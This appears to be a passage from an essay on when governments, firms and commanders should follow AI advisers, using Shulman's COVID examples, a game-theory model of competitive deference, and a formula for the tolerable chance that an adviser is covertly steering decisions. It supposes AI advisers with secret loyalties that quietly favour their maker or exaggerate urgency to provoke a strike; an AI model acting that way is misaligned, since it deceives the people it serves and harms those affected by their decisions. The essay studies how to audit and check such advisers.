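The case for relying on AI advisers is clearest in disasters where better decisions could have reduced the harm. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman estimated that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in damage and described the points at which trusted advice might have helped.

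Local officials in Wuhan had career reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. If both levels had trusted the same AI, the officials could have reported the outbreak and defended their decision by citing the AI's advice. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test for the virus while stopping others from testing. Shulman thinks an AI adviser could have shown the president how the delay would affect his chances of re-election and recommended overruling the agency.

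Shulman's adviser would also have pushed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It would have warned of delays caused by quarrels over how to produce the virus for the trial, or by a commission that took the weekend off instead of deciding three days earlier. European governments haggled over vaccine prices, and Shulman estimates that they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Later, an AI that conservatives trusted could have told them that refusing vaccines was killing their own voters.

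Sceptics have three main replies, the first of which is that some things can't be known in advance. In January 2020 nobody had the data to say how deadly the virus was, and an honest AI could have given only a wide range. But avoiding several of the mistakes Shulman lists didn't require a precise forecast. For example, blocking other people's tests when your own doesn't work is a bad idea whether the virus kills one patient in 50 or one in 500.

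Sceptics also say that politics is about power, so better knowledge might only help rivals fight. Shulman answers that leaders in office usually want results that voters will like, and that a party that deliberately made a pandemic worse would horrify the public. He concedes that this works only if voters blame the right people, which they often don't. He hopes that even 5% of voters could swing elections if they used honest AI to work out who was responsible.

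People may also ignore the advice. Shulman replies that a president doesn't need to convince everyone, only to have an AI that the president's own allies built or audited. This is plausible for a president who wants a vaccine sooner, but it doesn't help when the president dislikes the AI's answer.

Shulman makes a persuasive case for how much good advice could be worth, but he chose his examples knowing which advice would have been right. Much of the knowledge behind that advice was also available at the time. For example, anyone can work out without AI that if a $10 trillion pandemic comes once in 50 years, the expected cost is $200 billion a year. Leaders often lacked a source that everyone trusted enough to act on. An AI could become that source, but if officials from Wuhan to Washington had all trusted one AI and it had been wrong, they would have made the same mistake at once.

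### Losing to rivals who accept better advice

Some people think competition will settle whether to defer to AI advisers. They argue that if the advisers make better decisions, the companies, armies and governments that follow them will beat those that don't, and soon only the followers will be left. Qureshi warns in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that groups with better forecasting or negotiating tools could gain illegitimate advantages over groups without them. Qureshi also expects AI to speed up events so much that leaders may have months for decisions that once took years, which would leave less time to check advice.

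Shulman says that in a world with thousands or millions of robots for every person, an army that did without AI would be close to disarming. He hopes countries will agree to disarm, but any such agreement would need a way to stop a country that broke it.

Competition can create real pressure to defer to AI even if everyone would be better off resisting it. Suppose two rival countries each consider handing strategy to an AI. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gains 10 from the advantage but loses 4 from the added risk of disaster, for a total of 6, and its rival loses 10. If both do, the advantages cancel out and each gets −4 from the risk. Each country does better by deferring whatever the other does, so both defer and end up worse off than if neither had. But if the risk were worth −12, a country would do better to refuse even after its rival had accepted, since losing 10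 is better than losing 12.

Competitive pressure to follow advice one cannot check is strong when one side's gain is the other's loss, the advantage comes quickly, and the risk from the adviser is smaller than the harm a rival could do. Supermarkets setting prices may be in that position. Health ministries mostly aren't, because everyone is safer when a neighbouring country handles an epidemic better. Competition also selects advisers that win, whether or not they are honest. A company will soon drop an AI that loses money, but it may keep one for years that makes plenty of money and quietly favours its maker.

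Leaders could also use AI advice to escape this trap. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, suggests that if rival governments had advisers that reasoned in ways they all trusted, each would understand the danger and know that the others did too, so they could agree to hold back. In the example above, such an agreement would move both countries from −4 to 0. Goldhaber assumes that the advisers give good answers and admits that confirming this might be too hard. The countries would also need a way to verify that neither had secretly gone ahead.

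### A rule for deciding when to follow

A leader can use one calculation to weigh the benefit of better advice against the danger of being steered. Suppose again that the leader is right 70% of the time and an honest adviser 90%, and that a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Deciding alone is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and following an honest adviser is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

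Now let s be the chance that the adviser is steering on this particular decision, and C the loss if it is. Following the advice is better than deciding alone if

$$(1-s)\times 0.8 - s\,C > 0.4, \quad \text{which means} \quad s < \frac{0.4}{0.8 + C}$$

If steering would do 1 unit of harm, the leader should follow the advice as long as the chance of steering is below 22%. If it would do 100 units of harm, the chance has to be below 0.4%. An audit that cut the chance of a secret loyalty to 2.7%, as in the earlier example, would be enough for the first decision, since 2.7% is well below 22%, but it is still far above the limit for the second.

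The limit changes if the leader can undo a decision or check part of the advice. In the table, a leader whose check detects steering uses their own judgement instead, and the check never raises a false alarm.

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of steering |
|---|---|
| Steering costs 1 | 22% |
| Steering costs 100 | 0.4% |
| Steering costs 100, but nine times in ten the leader reverses the decision in time and loses only 1 | 3.4% |
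| Steering costs 100, and a check catches 75% of it | 1.6% |
| The same check, but waiting for it costs 0.3 | 0.4% |

The loss from waiting for a check can outweigh what the leader gains from the check. If the loss from the delay is more than 0.4, the leader does better to decide alone at once than to wait for checked advice, even if the adviser is certainly honest.

High stakes alone are not a reason to refuse advice. If a right decision gains 100, a wrong one loses 100 and a steered one also loses 100, the limit is again 22%. The limit is lower when a steered decision would be far worse than an ordinary mistake. That is quite possible, because whoever steers the decision may deliberately choose the most damaging option.

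Greater accuracy doesn't help much with this danger either. When steering causes a loss of 100, even an adviser that was always right when honest would raise the limit only from 0.4% to 0.6%. A leader facing such a decision should therefore care more about reversibility and checks than about small improvements in the model's ability.

The rule's weak point is s, a chance that nobody can measure directly and that a good record on routine questions doesn't reveal. A leader can still use the rule by first working out the highest value of s at which it favours following the advice, then asking whether any available evidence could show that s is that low.

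### A price, a school closure and a strike

Suppose an AI advises a supermarket chain to raise the price of coffee by 5%. A steered answer would cost about as much as an ordinary mistake, so the limit is around 22%, and the chain can try the new price in ten shops for a fortnight. The chief executive should follow the advice without spending more time on it. The chain should worry more about thousands of prices that are each slightly wrong in some supplier's favour. It could catch this by setting prices another way in a few shops and comparing their profits with those of the other shops over the year.

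An AI advises a health minister to order schools closed because a new virus is spreading. If steering would cause a loss of 10, the limit is 3.7%. If the order expires after two weeks unless the minister renews it, the possible loss might fall to 3, which would raise the limit to about 11%. But a new virus may lie outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, which is one of Lange's reasons for caution. If the AI is right only 75% of the time about new viruses, the limit for the two-week order falls to about 3%.

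Waiting does harm too. If cases double every three days, there will be 16 times as many by the end of a 12-day check. If the minister trusts the AI enough to act at all, she or he would do better to sign the short order straight away and have officials check the evidence while the order is in force.

During an epidemic, advice to keep schools open deserves more scrutiny than advice to close them, because nobody can undo two weeks of infections. A minister can reopen closed schools, although the children won't get the lost weeks back. Applying that scrutiny is hard because a tired minister will most want to accept the reassuring advice.

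Suppose an AI identifies a building as an enemy command post and recommends bombing it. An honest mistake could be as terrible as a steered one, but the commander can also hold fire. If destroying a real command post gains 1, hitting a building full of civilians loses 100, and holding fire is worth 0, the strike is worth making only if the chance that the building is a command post is above 100/101, or about 99%. Neither an AI that is certainly honest and right 90% of the time nor a commander who is right 70% of the time is reliable enough to justify the strike.

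If the adviser was right 99.5% of the time when honest, the strike would be worth making only if the chance that it was steering the commander was below about 0.5%. Supporting a figure that low would take about 600 checks on similar targets, all of them clean. But a command post will usually still be there tomorrow, so the commander can wait for an analyst to look at a recent picture of the site, which might have saved the school in Minab.

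The calculation changes if the target is a missile launcher about to fire. Suppose holding fire would lose 50 if the launcher is real. The confidence needed for a strike then drops from 99% to about 66%, and there is no time to consult an analyst. An adviser biased toward striking could make a strike more likely by claiming that the launch was minutes away, so the commander should confirm the urgency through a radar crew or another source that doesn't pass through the AI.
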